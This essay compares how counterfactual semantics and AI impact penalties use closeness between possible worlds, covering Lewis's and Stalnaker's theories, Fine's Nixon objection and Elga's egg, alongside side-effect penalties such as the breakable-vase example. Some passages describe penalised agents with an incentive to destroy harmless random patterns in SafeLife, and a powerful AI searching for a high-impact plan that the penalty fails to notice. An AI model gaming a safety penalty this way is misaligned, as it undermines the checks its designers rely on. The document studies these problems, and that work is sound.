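# Closeness of possible worlds in counterfactual semantics and AI impact penalties

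## What do theories of counterfactuals and AI impact penalties have in common?

Philosophers who study counterfactuals and designers of AI impact penalties both compare what happened with an alternative, and they describe the alternative as near or far. A counterfactual is a sentence of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so". Philosophers commonly explain such sentences with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, through all of space and time. On the usual account, a counterfactual is true when C holds in the worlds most like ours among those where A holds. An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to keep the agent from doing harm, in proportion to how far it changes the world. They measure the change against a baseline, which is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

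Suppose a robot crossing a room walks into a vase, and the vase breaks. Someone who studies counterfactuals will ask whether the vase would have broken if the robot had stood still. A designer of impact penalties will ask how much the robot changed, and needs the answer as a number. The two questions are connected because a broken vase is little evidence of what the robot changed if the vase would have broken anyway. The philosopher David Lewis argued more generally in *Causation* (1973) that a cause makes a difference, which must be "a difference from what would have happened without it".

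### Possible worlds and counterfactuals

In "if the robot had stood still, the vase would have survived", the robot's standing still is the antecedent (A) and the vase's survival is the consequent (C). Whether each part is true in the actual world does not determine whether the whole sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with two sentences whose parts are all false in the actual world. "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" is true, but "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" is false, given her criticism of consumerism.

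Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the closest A-world, meaning the possible world most similar to ours in which A is true. Lewis's 1973 version allows several worlds to tie for closest and, in its simpler form, requires C to be true in all of them. Hájek writes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) that philosophers still agree on this approach to an unusual extent, but he now rejects it and would replace it with conditional chances (roughly, the chance of C given A).

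A similarity ordering ranks possible worlds by how much they resemble a given world in the relevant respects. One can picture it as supplying a function f that takes a world w and an antecedent A and returns the A-worlds most similar to w. A counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent C is true at w if C holds in every world that f returns. Consider the counterfactual "if the robot had stood still, the vase would not have broken." In some possible worlds, the robot stands still and a falling chandelier breaks the vase. Those worlds do not make the counterfactual false, because they differ from the actual world in a way that the robot's standing still does not require. Which respects matter depends partly on context, and Lewis later proposed an order of priority among them.

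### Agents, rewards and penalties

Designers of impact penalties usually work with states, which are smaller than worlds. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a state describes the environment at one time step. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. States follow one another in time, whereas a possible world is a whole history. Bennett notes in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that worlds do not last through time and change, although it is convenient to talk as if they did.

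The vase comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their agent earns reward for getting from one point to another as quickly as possible, and the vase stands on the shortest path. Since the reward leaves vases out, the agent breaks it by default. A designer could add a term for vases, and then one for everything else that a robot might damage, but this takes a great deal of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex and varied environments. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a general penalty instead, so that at each step the agent receives

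$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at time step $t$. The resulting state is $s_{t+1}$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same time step. One possible baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had taken the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. The deviation measure $d$ gives the distance of the resulting state from the baseline, and the scaling factor $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts against the task reward.

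A made-up example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for the short path through the vase and 9 for the slightly longer path around it. The only deviation is a broken vase, which counts as 0.5 and is penalized once. With $\beta$ at 1, the short path is worth 9.5, so the robot breaks the vase. With $\beta$ at 4, the short path is worth 8, so the robot goes around. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which no agent can make without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop the agent from making one. Under the penalty, if the omelette has a reward of 10, doing nothing has a reward of 0 and the broken eggs also count as 0.5, the agent makes the omelette at either value of $\beta$.

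The general form is older than this example. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's utility as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the goal, $R$ is the penalty and $\mu$ is the scaling factor. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues proposed penalising the distance between the future states under the agent's policy and those under a policy of doing nothing, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) takes up this proposal. Researchers still use the same structure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that work on side effects typically defines a baseline and penalises deviations from it, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one such penalty but calibrates the scaling factor as the agent runs instead of fixing it.

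### Selecting a world and scoring an outcome

Each theory uses closeness for a different purpose. In the semantics of counterfactuals, the similarity ordering selects the worlds most like ours from all those where the robot stood still, and one then looks at the vase in those worlds. How far they are from ours no longer matters. Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Arregui (2025), in a work also titled *Counterfactuals*, recounts that Lewis meant they topple over in any state of affairs that resembles ours as much as their having no tails permits. A world of tailless kangaroos may be very remote, but this doesn't affect whether the kangaroos in it fall over.

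An impact penalty uses closeness to score a state against a baseline that designers have already stipulated. They might specify, for example, that the agent takes the no-op, and the environment's own dynamics (or a model of them) then determine the baseline state. Nobody looks for the most similar state in which the agent did nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein also settle their baseline, a world in which the AI never successfully starts up, before they consider how to measure difference. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, so a designer can change the measure without changing the baseline. In counterfactual semantics, by contrast, changing the similarity ordering can change which worlds determine whether a counterfactual is true.

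These authors' definitions seem to imply that an objection to a similarity ordering does not automatically carry over to a deviation measure, though none of the authors draws this conclusion. The nearest counterpart of choosing the closest worlds is choosing the baseline, which designers do without a measure of closeness. If an ordering ranks the chandelier worlds too close, we get the wrong answer about what would have happened to the vase. If a deviation measure gives vases too little weight, that answer may still be correct, but the robot's penalty for breaking the vase will be too small.

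One formula in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) uses both operations. It represents possible causes as binary strings and counts the places where two strings differ, so 0001 and 0010 are at distance two. It uses this distance to select the alternative to a cause, which is the nearest other string. To calculate the strength of the cause, it subtracts the probability of the effect given the alternative from the probability of the effect given the cause, then divides the result by the probability given the cause. The distance between the strings is not part of this score.

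Selection does not strictly need numbers, either. If we squared every distance between strings, the nearest string would still be the nearest. A similarity ordering need only rank worlds, although some authors go further, and *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (2022) proposes a metric between them. Hájek argues that even resemblance is dispensable as far as logic goes: one could order worlds by size or smelliness and validate the same patterns of inference. (He intends this as a criticism. Nobody would accept smelliness as a guide to which counterfactuals are true.)

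A penalty needs more than a ranking, because the agent has to trade deviation against reward. In the robot example with $\beta$ at 4, suppose a broken vase counts as 0.2 instead of 0.5. The broken vase still ranks as further from the baseline than the intact one, but the short path is now worth 9.2 against 9 for the detour, so the robot takes the short path and breaks the vase.

The theories also differ in what happens after the measure is chosen. Evaluating a counterfactual does not change the actual world, whereas training pushes an agent towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward after the penalty. The agent is not penalised for damage that the measure overlooks, and it has a reason to undo any harmless change that the measure counts as deviation. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tests agents for side effects in a game-like environment where new patterns appeared at random while the agent worked.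 A penalised agent had an incentive to destroy these patterns, since this brought the environment closer to its initial configuration.

Armstrong and Levinstein design their penalty with such a search in mind. It would cover millions or even billions of varied facts, like the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that a powerful AI could not find a high-impact plan that leaves all of these facts undisturbed. A similarity ordering doesn't need this protection, because although philosophers search hard for cases it gets wrong, finding one does not change the world the ordering describes.

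### Who has drawn the comparison

Writers on impact penalties have mentioned the philosophy of counterfactuals only briefly. Armstrong and Levinstein do so in a footnote. Their penalty compares the probabilities of various outcomes given that the AI is on with their probabilities given that it is off. These are ordinary conditional probabilities, so the AI's being off can be evidence about other things. For example, the AI might be off because the power has failed across the city, in which case much else will be different too. In the footnote, they suggest that "subjunctive or counterfactual suppositions" may be preferable for anyone interested in the AI's causal consequences, but they set these aside for simplicity. This probably matters little in their setup, where the start signal passes through something noisy, like an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of interruption. They introduce the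 gas to keep the probability that the AI starts below 1, but an interruption of that sort would also be evidence of very little else. The footnote concerns how to arrive at the baseline, so it bears on selecting and not on scoring.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the design of a low-impact agent into three parts: choosing a default world, or baseline, for comparison, measuring differences from it, and predicting what an action will do. It observes that the centuries-old literature on counterfactual and causal reasoning should already hint that baselines are harder to define than they seem. The paper offers this only as a hint, and the three baselines it goes on to discuss come from AI research.

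In related work, *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) applies Lewis's criteria of similarity to ethical questions about machine learning, not to penalties on agents. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the language of causal models to specify which of an AI agent's actions an insurer should price. An action counts as having a side effect if, compared with a null action, it changes the probabilities of designated external states, such as a bank ledger or a database, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change.

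*Distance Functions are Hard* (2019), a forum post presented as a warning about a failed line of research, makes the most direct comparison. It begins with the sentence "If Lincoln were not assassinated, he would not have been impeached". Lincoln might have survived his wounds, Booth might have missed, or someone might have discovered the plot the day before. We have to pick the world closest to ours, and the post argues that it is very difficult to compare any two of these worlds in a principled way. It adds in parentheses that the naive idea for a low-impact agent is also to define a distance, this time on counterfactual states of the world. The post treats both as cases of a missing distance function, although a distance would select among the Lincoln worlds in the first case and score an agent's effects against an already chosen baseline in the second. It concludes with "medium confidence"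 that the distance people want probably depends on their values. This conclusion is disputed in the comments, but the worry could apply to either use.

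## How does closeness between possible worlds decide whether a counterfactual is true?

### One closest world or several

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, based his rule on Frank Ramsey's test for whether you accept an "if" sentence, in which you add the antecedent to your beliefs and see whether you then believe the consequent. Stalnaker extended the test to antecedents you think false, where you also have to give up whatever beliefs conflict with them. A possible world resembles such a revised set of beliefs, except that it settles whether every statement is true or false. Stalnaker therefore held that "if A, then C" is true when C is true in the closest world where A is true.

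His version of the selection function f returns a single A-world, and he puts further conditions on it. If A is already true in the actual world, f must select the actual world, since no other world resembles it as much as it resembles itself. Philosophers call this condition centering. The selections must also fit together into one ordering. Suppose the world that f selects for A is also a B-world, and the world it selects for B is also an A-world. Each was then a candidate both times, so they must be the same world. (For impossible antecedents, Stalnaker adds an absurd world in which everything is true.)

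Centering matters when an antecedent turns out to be true. Someone who accepts that the vase would have survived if the robot had stood still, and then learns that the robot did stand still, can conclude that the vase survived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, it is enough for this inference that the actual world is among the closest, which is a weaker condition than full centering. Under full centering, any two truths make a true counterfactual, however unrelated they are. For example, if the robot stood still and it rained in Lima, the counterfactual "if the robot had stood still, it would have rained in Lima" is true. Some philosophers object to this result, and a few, including Bennett in the 1970s, have settled for the weaker condition.

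Stalnaker's rule needs a unique closest world, and there may not be one. *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (Rieger, 2017) revisits W. V. Quine's example of the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither world is obviously closer. Lewis lets the two worlds tie, and since neither consequent holds in both, he counts both counterfactuals as false. Stalnaker holds that the ordering is vague here, so neither counterfactual is definitely true or definitely false. He can then keep the principle that either "if A, C" or "if A, not C" is true, however one resolves the vagueness. Lewis has to give up this principle, but he can explain "might" simply. On his account, "if A had been true, C might have been true" holds when C is true in at least one of the closest A-worlds.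 With only one closest world, "would" and "might" would mean the same thing, so Stalnaker has to explain "might" differently, as a remark about what is possible for all we know.

There may also be no closest world at all. Lewis asked his readers to look at a printed line one inch long and suppose that it had been longer. A world where it measures 1.1 inches seems closer than one where it measures 1.2, a world with 1.05 closer still, and so on without end. To assume that such a series always stops somewhere is to make what philosophers call the limit assumption. Lewis's official rule does without it. Treat A and C as the sets of worlds where they are true, and write $w <_{@} v$ for "w is closer to the actual world than v". If there are any A-worlds, the counterfactual is true exactly when

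$$\exists w \in A \cap C \;\; \forall v \in A \setminus C : \; w <_{@} v$$

The counterfactual "If A were true, C would be true" is true when some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than every world where A is true and C is false. By this test, "If the line had been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than two inches" is true, because a world where the line is one and a half inches long is closer than any world where it is two inches or longer.

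Dropping the assumption has an odd consequence. Suppose closer always means shorter. Then, for any length, however small, had the line been longer than an inch, it would have exceeded an inch by less than that length. These counterfactuals are all true, yet their consequents together imply that the line would not have exceeded an inch at all. Stalnaker replies that in most contexts differences below some threshold, perhaps a millimetre, do not count towards closeness, so the series of ever closer worlds does end. In ordinary cases it matters little who is right, and speaking of "the closest A-worlds" is usually harmless.

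### Adding to the antecedent

Stalnaker used a match to show how counterfactuals differ from stricter kinds of "if". The claim that this match would light if I struck it doesn't imply that it would light if I had soaked it in water overnight and then struck it. Ranking possible worlds by their closeness to the actual world explains why.

| World | Struck (A) | Soaked (B) | Lights (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
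| Actual world | no | no | no |
| Closest | yes | no | yes |
| Next | yes | yes | no |
| Most remote | yes | yes | yes |

Let A be "the match is struck", B be "the match is wet", and C be "the match lights". To evaluate "if A, C", we go to the closest world where A is true. The match lights there, so the counterfactual is true. To evaluate "if A and B, C", we go to the closest world where both A and B are true. The match doesn't light there, so this counterfactual is false. A wet match does light in the most remote world, but that world breaks the laws of nature. The ranking of worlds is the same in both cases, but adding B rules out the world that made the first counterfactual true.

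This could not happen if a counterfactual covered every A-world within some fixed range, because whatever holds in all of those worlds also holds in the ones where B is true. Lewis used longer series of counterfactuals to argue against any fixed range. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes one about a party that would have been lively if Otto had come, dreary if Otto and Anna had both come, and lively again if Waldo had come as well. Chains of counterfactuals can fail for the same reason. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. But if he had been born a Russian, he would not have been a traitor. The chain fails because the second counterfactual is about the closest worlds where Hoover is a communist, and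 in those worlds he is still an American.

Some philosophers defend the fixed range by letting conversation change it. On Ken Warmbrōd's account, speakers who discuss striking a match take for granted that it is dry, and mentioning a soaked match forces them to widen the range. As some evidence for this approach, "If I had shirked my duty and you had too, harm would have ensued; if I had shirked my duty, no harm would have ensued" sounds wrong, but the same two sentences sound fine in the opposite order. On the similarity account the order shouldn't matter, so its defenders need a separate explanation. The main entry on counterfactuals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as open. Warmbrōd's account also needs a similarity ranking because, as the entry notes, his range contains the worlds at least as similar to ours as the most similar A-worlds.

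### Fine's objection

None of this specifies which worlds are closer. Stalnaker left that to the context of the conversation. In 1973, Lewis relied on the ordinary notion of overall similarity, the one we use to compare faces or towns. Two years later, Kit Fine showed that this notion gives the wrong answer.

Suppose that President Nixon had a working button that would launch a nuclear attack, that he never pressed it, and that no nuclear war ever happens. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But compare a world where he presses it and the missiles destroy civilisation with one where he presses it, the signal fails in the wire, and life goes on much as it does here. By any everyday standard the second world is far more like ours, so it should be the closer one and the counterfactual should be false. Bennett, who found the objection independently,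 observes that it threatens every counterfactual whose consequent would be a very large change.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, answered that the ranking behind a counterfactual need not be the one behind our offhand judgements of similarity. He credits his argument for this to Pavel Tichý and Richard Hall. In the Nixon case, we would accept that if he had pressed the button, the world would have been very different, and that if he had pressed it and the signal had died, the world would not have been very different. Every world where he presses and the signal dies is a world where he presses, so the closest world where he presses is at least as close as the closest one where he presses and the signal dies. If a single ranking governed both the counterfactuals and the phrase "very different", the closest world where he presses couldn't be very different either,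 which contradicts the first judgement. Anyone who accepts both judgements must therefore allow two rankings.

The argument shows that Lewis may use a special ranking, but not what the ranking is like. To find out, he compared four kinds of world where Nixon presses the button.

### The four candidates

Lewis calls the starting world $w_0$. Nixon doesn't press the button at time t, no nuclear war ever occurs, and the launch system is automatic and in perfect order. The laws of $w_0$ are deterministic, which Lewis defines in terms of pairs of worlds: two worlds that both obey the laws perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. It follows that no world can share the past of $w_0$, obey its laws throughout and still contain the button-press. Something has to give. Lewis speaks of a miracle where events in another world break the laws of $w_0$. (No world breaks its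 own laws, since a law has no exceptions in its own world.)

$w_1$ is exactly like $w_0$ until shortly before t, when a small miracle occurs, such as perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. He presses the button, events unfold according to the laws of nature, and the nuclear war follows. We think this is what would have happened, so Lewis needs a ranking that puts $w_1$ first.

World $w_2$ contains no miracle. Nixon presses the button there as a lawful result of earlier events, so $w_2$ differs from $w_0$ at every earlier time. Lewis sees no guarantee that the differences shrink further back in time, because small differences have too many chances to grow into large ones. For $w_1$ to be closer than $w_2$, a long stretch of exact agreement with $w_0$ must outweigh a small miracle.

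The world $w_3$, which comes from Fine, begins like $w_1$, with a small miracle before t. Soon after t, a second small miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets, so there is no war. Still, $w_3$ never again matches $w_0$ exactly. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, he has drunk more of his gin, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying the image of his finger is on its way into space. For $w_1$ to be closer to $w_0$ than $w_3$ is, this sort of approximate agreement must matter less than avoiding a second small miracle.

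In $w_4$, Nixon presses the button, and then a big, varied miracle stops the signal and removes every trace of what he did: it wipes off the fingerprints, falsifies his memories, restores the tape and removes the image from the escaping light. Soon after t, $w_4$ matches $w_0$ exactly again, and it does so forever. This takes many different violations of law, because making a current vanish is nothing like rearranging magnetised grains on a tape. For $w_1$ to be closer to $w_0$ than $w_4$ is, avoiding a big miracle must count for more than an entire future of exact agreement.

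| World | Big miracle | Exact match with $w_0$ | Small miracles | Rough likeness to $w_0$ after t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | no | until shortly before t | one | none |
| $w_2$ | no | never | none | not guaranteed |
| $w_3$ | no | until shortly before t | two | close, at least for a while |
| $w_4$ | yes | always, except around t | one, before t | exact match returns |

The three comparisons link up into a single order. Avoiding big miracles outweighs exact match (from $w_4$), exact match outweighs avoiding small miracles (from $w_2$), and avoiding small miracles outweighs approximate likeness (from $w_3$). Lewis's priorities are therefore:

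1. Avoid big, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Make the region of space and time with exact match as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that concern us greatly.

Lewis speaks of "weights or priorities" and doesn't choose between them. Bennett suggests that the items may be strictly ranked, so that a lower one counts only when worlds tie on the higher ones. The Nixon example seems too weak to establish a strict ranking. The comparison with $w_2$ shows that a whole past of exact match outweighs one small miracle, but not that an extra second of it would outweigh a dozen.

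Lewis designed his list of priorities for deterministic worlds. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2025) starts from his truth condition and top two priorities, then names two obstacles to applying them to quantum theory: Lewis assumes that the laws are deterministic and that there is a fact about the physical state of the world at every point in space and time.

### Why near misses earn so little

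Under the second priority, exact agreement is nearly the most important thing, but under the fourth, agreement that falls just short of exact counts for almost nothing. This combination looks strange, and Lewis admits that it isn't intuitively obvious and that people don't judge similarity this way when asked.

The reason is that approximate agreement after t takes a much smaller miracle than exact agreement. One small miracle in a wire is enough to make the future of $w_3$ resemble that of $w_0$ in every way most people care about. If the ranking gave that resemblance more weight than the miracle, $w_3$ would be closer to $w_0$ than $w_1$ is, and Fine would be right. Exact agreement would also require removing every trace. Under a ranking that counts only exact agreement, a fingerprint matters as much as a war, because either one ends the region of perfect match. So $w_1$ and $w_3$ tie on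 agreement after t, and the extra miracle in $w_3$ makes $w_1$ the closer world.

Lewis also suspects that $w_3$ would drift away from $w_0$ in time. Nixon's memoirs might be more sanctimonious, which might change a few hundred readers, some of whom would make different decisions at crucial moments. This makes it easier to accept that approximate agreement counts for little, but Lewis says his case does not depend on the drift.

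Lewis was less sure whether approximate similarity should count for little or for nothing, because he knew of examples supporting each answer. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, argues that it should count for nothing. The only example that had led Lewis to give it any weight involves tossing an indeterministic coin, but he had written the priorities for deterministic worlds.

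A ranking of this kind is suited to selecting the world that decides a counterfactual, but badly suited to measuring how much harm an action did. It places $w_1$, where there is a nuclear war, closer to $w_0$ than $w_3$, where there is none. That is the right order for working out what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button. But if someone used the ranking to measure harm, with $w_0$ as the baseline, the action that led to war would get the smaller penalty. Lewis does not propose using it this way.

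### Keeping the past fixed

Lewis could also have answered Fine by banning miracles altogether, since the dying current in $w_3$ is a miracle. Bennett asks why he didn't. Under a ban, the closest pressing-worlds would be lawful ones like $w_2$, which would differ from ours throughout the past. Lewis's main objection is that we would then have to reason from changes in the present to changes in the past, which he calls backtracking.

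He illustrates the trouble with an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But we can also argue that Jack would help. Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel yesterday, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help him.

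Lewis thinks each answer is right in its own context. Counterfactuals are vague, and people settle the vagueness differently on different occasions. On what he calls the standard resolution, the past stays as it was. The quarrel has still happened, a small miracle today lets Jim overcome his pride, and Jack refuses. A backtracking argument can get listeners to switch to another resolution for a while, and speakers often mark the switch with constructions like "would have to have been". The four priorities describe only the standard resolution.

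Bennett had once used Downing's example himself, but by 1984 he thought it was a muddle. Someone who argues for the second answer keeps Jim's pride and forgets Jack's anger, and someone who argues for the first does the reverse. The conflict disappears if we keep the same facts about today in both arguments. If Jim asks while Jack is still angry, and we trace events back under the actual laws, we will probably find that Jim has forgotten the quarrel or that Jack falsely remembers one. We won't find a peaceful yesterday followed by a generous Jack. Bennett's own theory works this way. He looks for worlds that resemble ours at the time of the antecedent and follows the laws from there in both directions, with no miracles.

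I think Bennett is right that no contradiction threatens.

Bennett has less to say against Lewis's other worry, which came from an early review by Bennett himself. The worry is that if the past varies with every supposition about the present, we know far too little to tell which counterfactuals are true. Bennett answers that we normally assume the relevant past facts hold in the closest worlds, unless we see a reason to doubt it. This describes how people talk well enough, whereas Lewis's ranking justifies the assumption.

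Lewis considers a more direct way to keep the past fixed, which he calls Analysis 1. It applies when the antecedent A is about a particular time. The relevant worlds are those in which A is true, history matches ours exactly until a short transition period before that time, our laws hold afterwards, and events in between differ from ours no more than A requires. The counterfactual is true if C holds in all of these worlds. The transition period prevents absurd jumps. Without it, a match lying a foot from the striking surface until the moment it is struck would have to cover that foot instantly.

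In the Nixon case, the worlds that meet these conditions are the ones like $w_1$, so Analysis 1 gives the right answer without using similarity. Lewis rejects it for two reasons. It does not cover antecedents that concern no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails" or "if gravity went by the inverse cube of distance". The past's independence from the present is also built into it by stipulation. Time travel, precognition and faster-than-light particles may not exist, but people have told coherent stories about them, and Lewis thinks a theory of "if" should not rule them out in advance. He still thinks the correct theory should agree with Analysis 1 wherever Analysis 1 works.

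### Where the direction of time comes from

The four priorities do not distinguish past from future, so a second of exact match counts the same whether it comes before or after t. Yet the closest worlds share our past and differ in their future. Lewis attributes this asymmetry to which worlds are available. If $w_0$ is a world like ours, he thinks, a small miracle is enough to make another world depart from it, but only a big one can bring that world back to an exact match. If one small miracle after t could restore $w_0$ completely, the priorities would favour the resulting world at least as much as $w_1$.

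Lewis attributes this asymmetry to the traces that events leave. A determinant of a fact is a set of conditions at some time that, given the laws, are just enough to guarantee it. Most facts have few determinants at any earlier time, and even having two, as when two bullets pierce a victim's heart at once, is rare. At later times the same fact has a great many, because different combinations of fingerprints, memories, recordings and scattered light may each be enough to determine what happened. A world can therefore depart from $w_0$ by breaking only the few links through which the past determines that Nixon does not press the button, but to return it has to break an enormous number of links to the future, all of different kinds. Lewis compares this with Karl Popper's point that waves commonly spread out from a point, so that countless small samples of the wave each determine what happened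 at the source. Waves that contract to a point from all sides would be just as lawful, but we never see them.

Bennett points out that a small miracle can make two worlds converge. Suppose $w_2$ is a lawful world that exactly matches $w_1$ from the button-press onwards. The few neurons that fire in $w_1$ then bring it into perfect agreement with $w_2$. This doesn't refute Lewis, who claims only that two worlds that were once alike and have diverged cannot become alike again through a small miracle. His claim depends on what our world happens to be like. In a world that contains a single atom, converging again would be as easy as diverging, and Lewis accepts that the future there would not depend on the present in any way that the past does not. He also regrets that he cannot connect his asymmetry with the growth of entropy, the best-known asymmetry in physics.

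This explanation is the best reason to prefer the ranking to Analysis 1. Bennett remarks that a ranking that simply treated departures as reducing closeness less than returns do would look like drastic gerrymandering. Lewis instead ranks miracles by size and variety, which is natural even by everyday standards. The difference between departing and returning then follows from the facts about traces.

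### Does the theory predict anything?

Lewis is open about how he arrived at the priorities. He started from counterfactuals that we already accept and looked for a ranking of worlds that would make them true, rather than first deciding what makes worlds similar and then checking the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "a kind of curve-fitting", and Rieger writes that Lewis "reverse engineered" the rules from our intuitions without any independent argument for them. If the ranking is whatever gives the right answers, the theory may seem impossible to refute and uninformative.

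Part of the theory escapes this charge because it doesn't depend on any particular ranking. Whatever makes worlds close, the theory implies that adding to an antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one, which people who defend a fixed range dispute. But Lewis calls the general rule "only a skeleton", and the rule does little to predict whether a given counterfactual is true. Specifying the form of the ranking more precisely does not help much. *A Logic of Stability* (2025) replaces the intuitive notion of closeness with an ultrametric, a distance on which no two worlds are further apart than the larger of their distances from any third, but says that this choice is not meant to settle what similarity between worlds is in general.

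The four priorities are easier to refute. Bennett argues that they are not trivial, because it is a substantive hypothesis that some relation worth calling overall similarity gives the right results. Lewis derived their order from one example about Nixon, but it also applies to counterfactuals about coats, coins and elections, which he did not use to derive it. The order has predictive content because it can give wrong answers about these other cases, and philosophers have argued that it sometimes does.

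The charge is stronger when applied to context. Lewis holds that different occasions call for different rankings of worlds. His example is Caesar in command in the Korean War: we may say that he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. A defender faced with an awkward case can therefore say that the speakers were not using the standard resolution. Lewis limits this excuse somewhat, because he expects special resolutions to leave signs in the grammar and to lapse when the conversation moves on. But he gives no general rule for telling in advance which resolution is in force, so it is hard to say how many failures would be enough to reject the priorities.

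Rieger also argues that even a ranking that matched every confident judgement would show only how people judge counterfactuals. It would give us no reason to think that the judgements track anything independent of human interests, and Rieger concludes that counterfactuals are unfit to describe a mind-independent reality. Lewis concedes some of this, accepting that the vagueness of similarity carries over to his own account of causation. The concession matters very little for deciding whether the robot broke the vase, because almost any reasonable ranking gives the same answer, but it matters more when reasonable rankings disagree.

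## Which cases does Lewis's ranking of worlds get wrong?

Changing Lewis's four priorities would fix some of the mistakes critics have found in his ranking. Other mistakes seem to arise under any ranking, and these count against explaining counterfactuals by closeness at all.

### The egg that nobody cracked

Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001), disputes Lewis's claim that only a big miracle can bring a world into exact agreement with ours after an event that happens in only one of them. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. Lewis's candidate for the closest world where she doesn't crack it departs from ours just before 8:00, when a small miracle makes her put the egg back in the refrigerator. Elga looks for a rival world where Gretta never cracked an egg, the miracle happens at 8:05,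 and everything afterwards matches our world exactly. On Lewis's view, that miracle would have to produce the cooked egg, Gretta's memory of cracking it and every other trace at once.

Elga assumes Newtonian laws, under which the exact state of the world at 8:05 fixes both its past and its future. If we reverse the velocity of every particle in that state, the particles retrace their paths. The egg gives up its heat to the pan and turns raw, and vibrations and air waves converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it. The laws allow this, but it needs an enormous number of molecules to move in exactly the right way. If we shift a few molecules in the pan, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. The egg sits on the pan and cools. Elga supports this with a standard result from statistical mechanics, which says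 that only a tiny and widely scattered fraction of the microscopic states in which a cooked egg sits on a pan lead to anything so strange. Almost every neighbouring state therefore has an ordinary future.

The same is true of the original state with past and future swapped. If we shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and use the laws to work out what came before, we get a past in which nobody cracked the egg. Instead, a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan long ago, grew fresher, warmed up, and by 8:05 looked just like an egg that Gretta had cooked. A small miracle then moves the few misplaced molecules to where they are in our world, and from then on the two worlds match exactly.

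According to Elga, Lewis wrongly assumed that a world where Gretta doesn't crack the egg contains no traces of her cracking it until the miracle creates them. In Elga's world the traces are already there, and all of them are false because she never cracked the egg. He expects the same of many everyday processes that we never see in reverse, such as milk mixing into coffee or a glass shattering.

Lewis's candidate and Elga's now contain one small miracle each, so their ranking depends on the second priority, the size of the region that matches our world. Lewis's candidate matches our past and Elga's matches our future. Dohrn (2019), in *Should Special Science Laws Be Written into the Semantics of Counterfactuals?*, notes that Elga's can have the larger region of match if the universe had a beginning and has more time ahead of it than behind it. Lewis's ranking would then make it true that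 if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg at 8:00, she wouldn't have taken it out of the refrigerator at 7:55. If the two worlds tie, it isn't even true that the pan would have contained no cooked egg.

### What the replies to Elga cost

Bennett reports Lewis's reply that "counter-entropic funnybusiness" such as reverse rotting makes a world less similar to ours in the same way that miracles do, although it breaks no fundamental law. Jeffrey Dunn turned this into a general criterion in 2011 by adding a priority against breaking the laws of the special sciences, such as biology and economics. He counts thermodynamics among these sciences. Under its second law, heat can't flow by itself from a cooler place to a hotter one. The slime in Gretta's pan breaks this law because it has to draw heat from cooler surroundings to reach cooking temperature.

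Dohrn thinks Dunn's proposal fails. Dunn ranks the new priority fourth, below the size of the region of perfect match, so a long enough future would still put Elga's world ahead. To prevent this, Dunn says we should not weigh past match against future match. But suppose world A has more past match than world B, B has more future match, and we therefore call them equally close. A world C with the same past match as A and slightly less future match would also be as close as B. A and C would then have to be equally close, although A is plainly closer. If Dunn says instead that A and B cannot be compared, he gives up the complete ranking that Lewis's theory depends on.

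The laws of special sciences can also depend on accidents. If lightning had struck the place where a crucial step towards DNA occurred, the laws of biology might have been different. Dunn's criterion seems to imply that they would have stayed the same.

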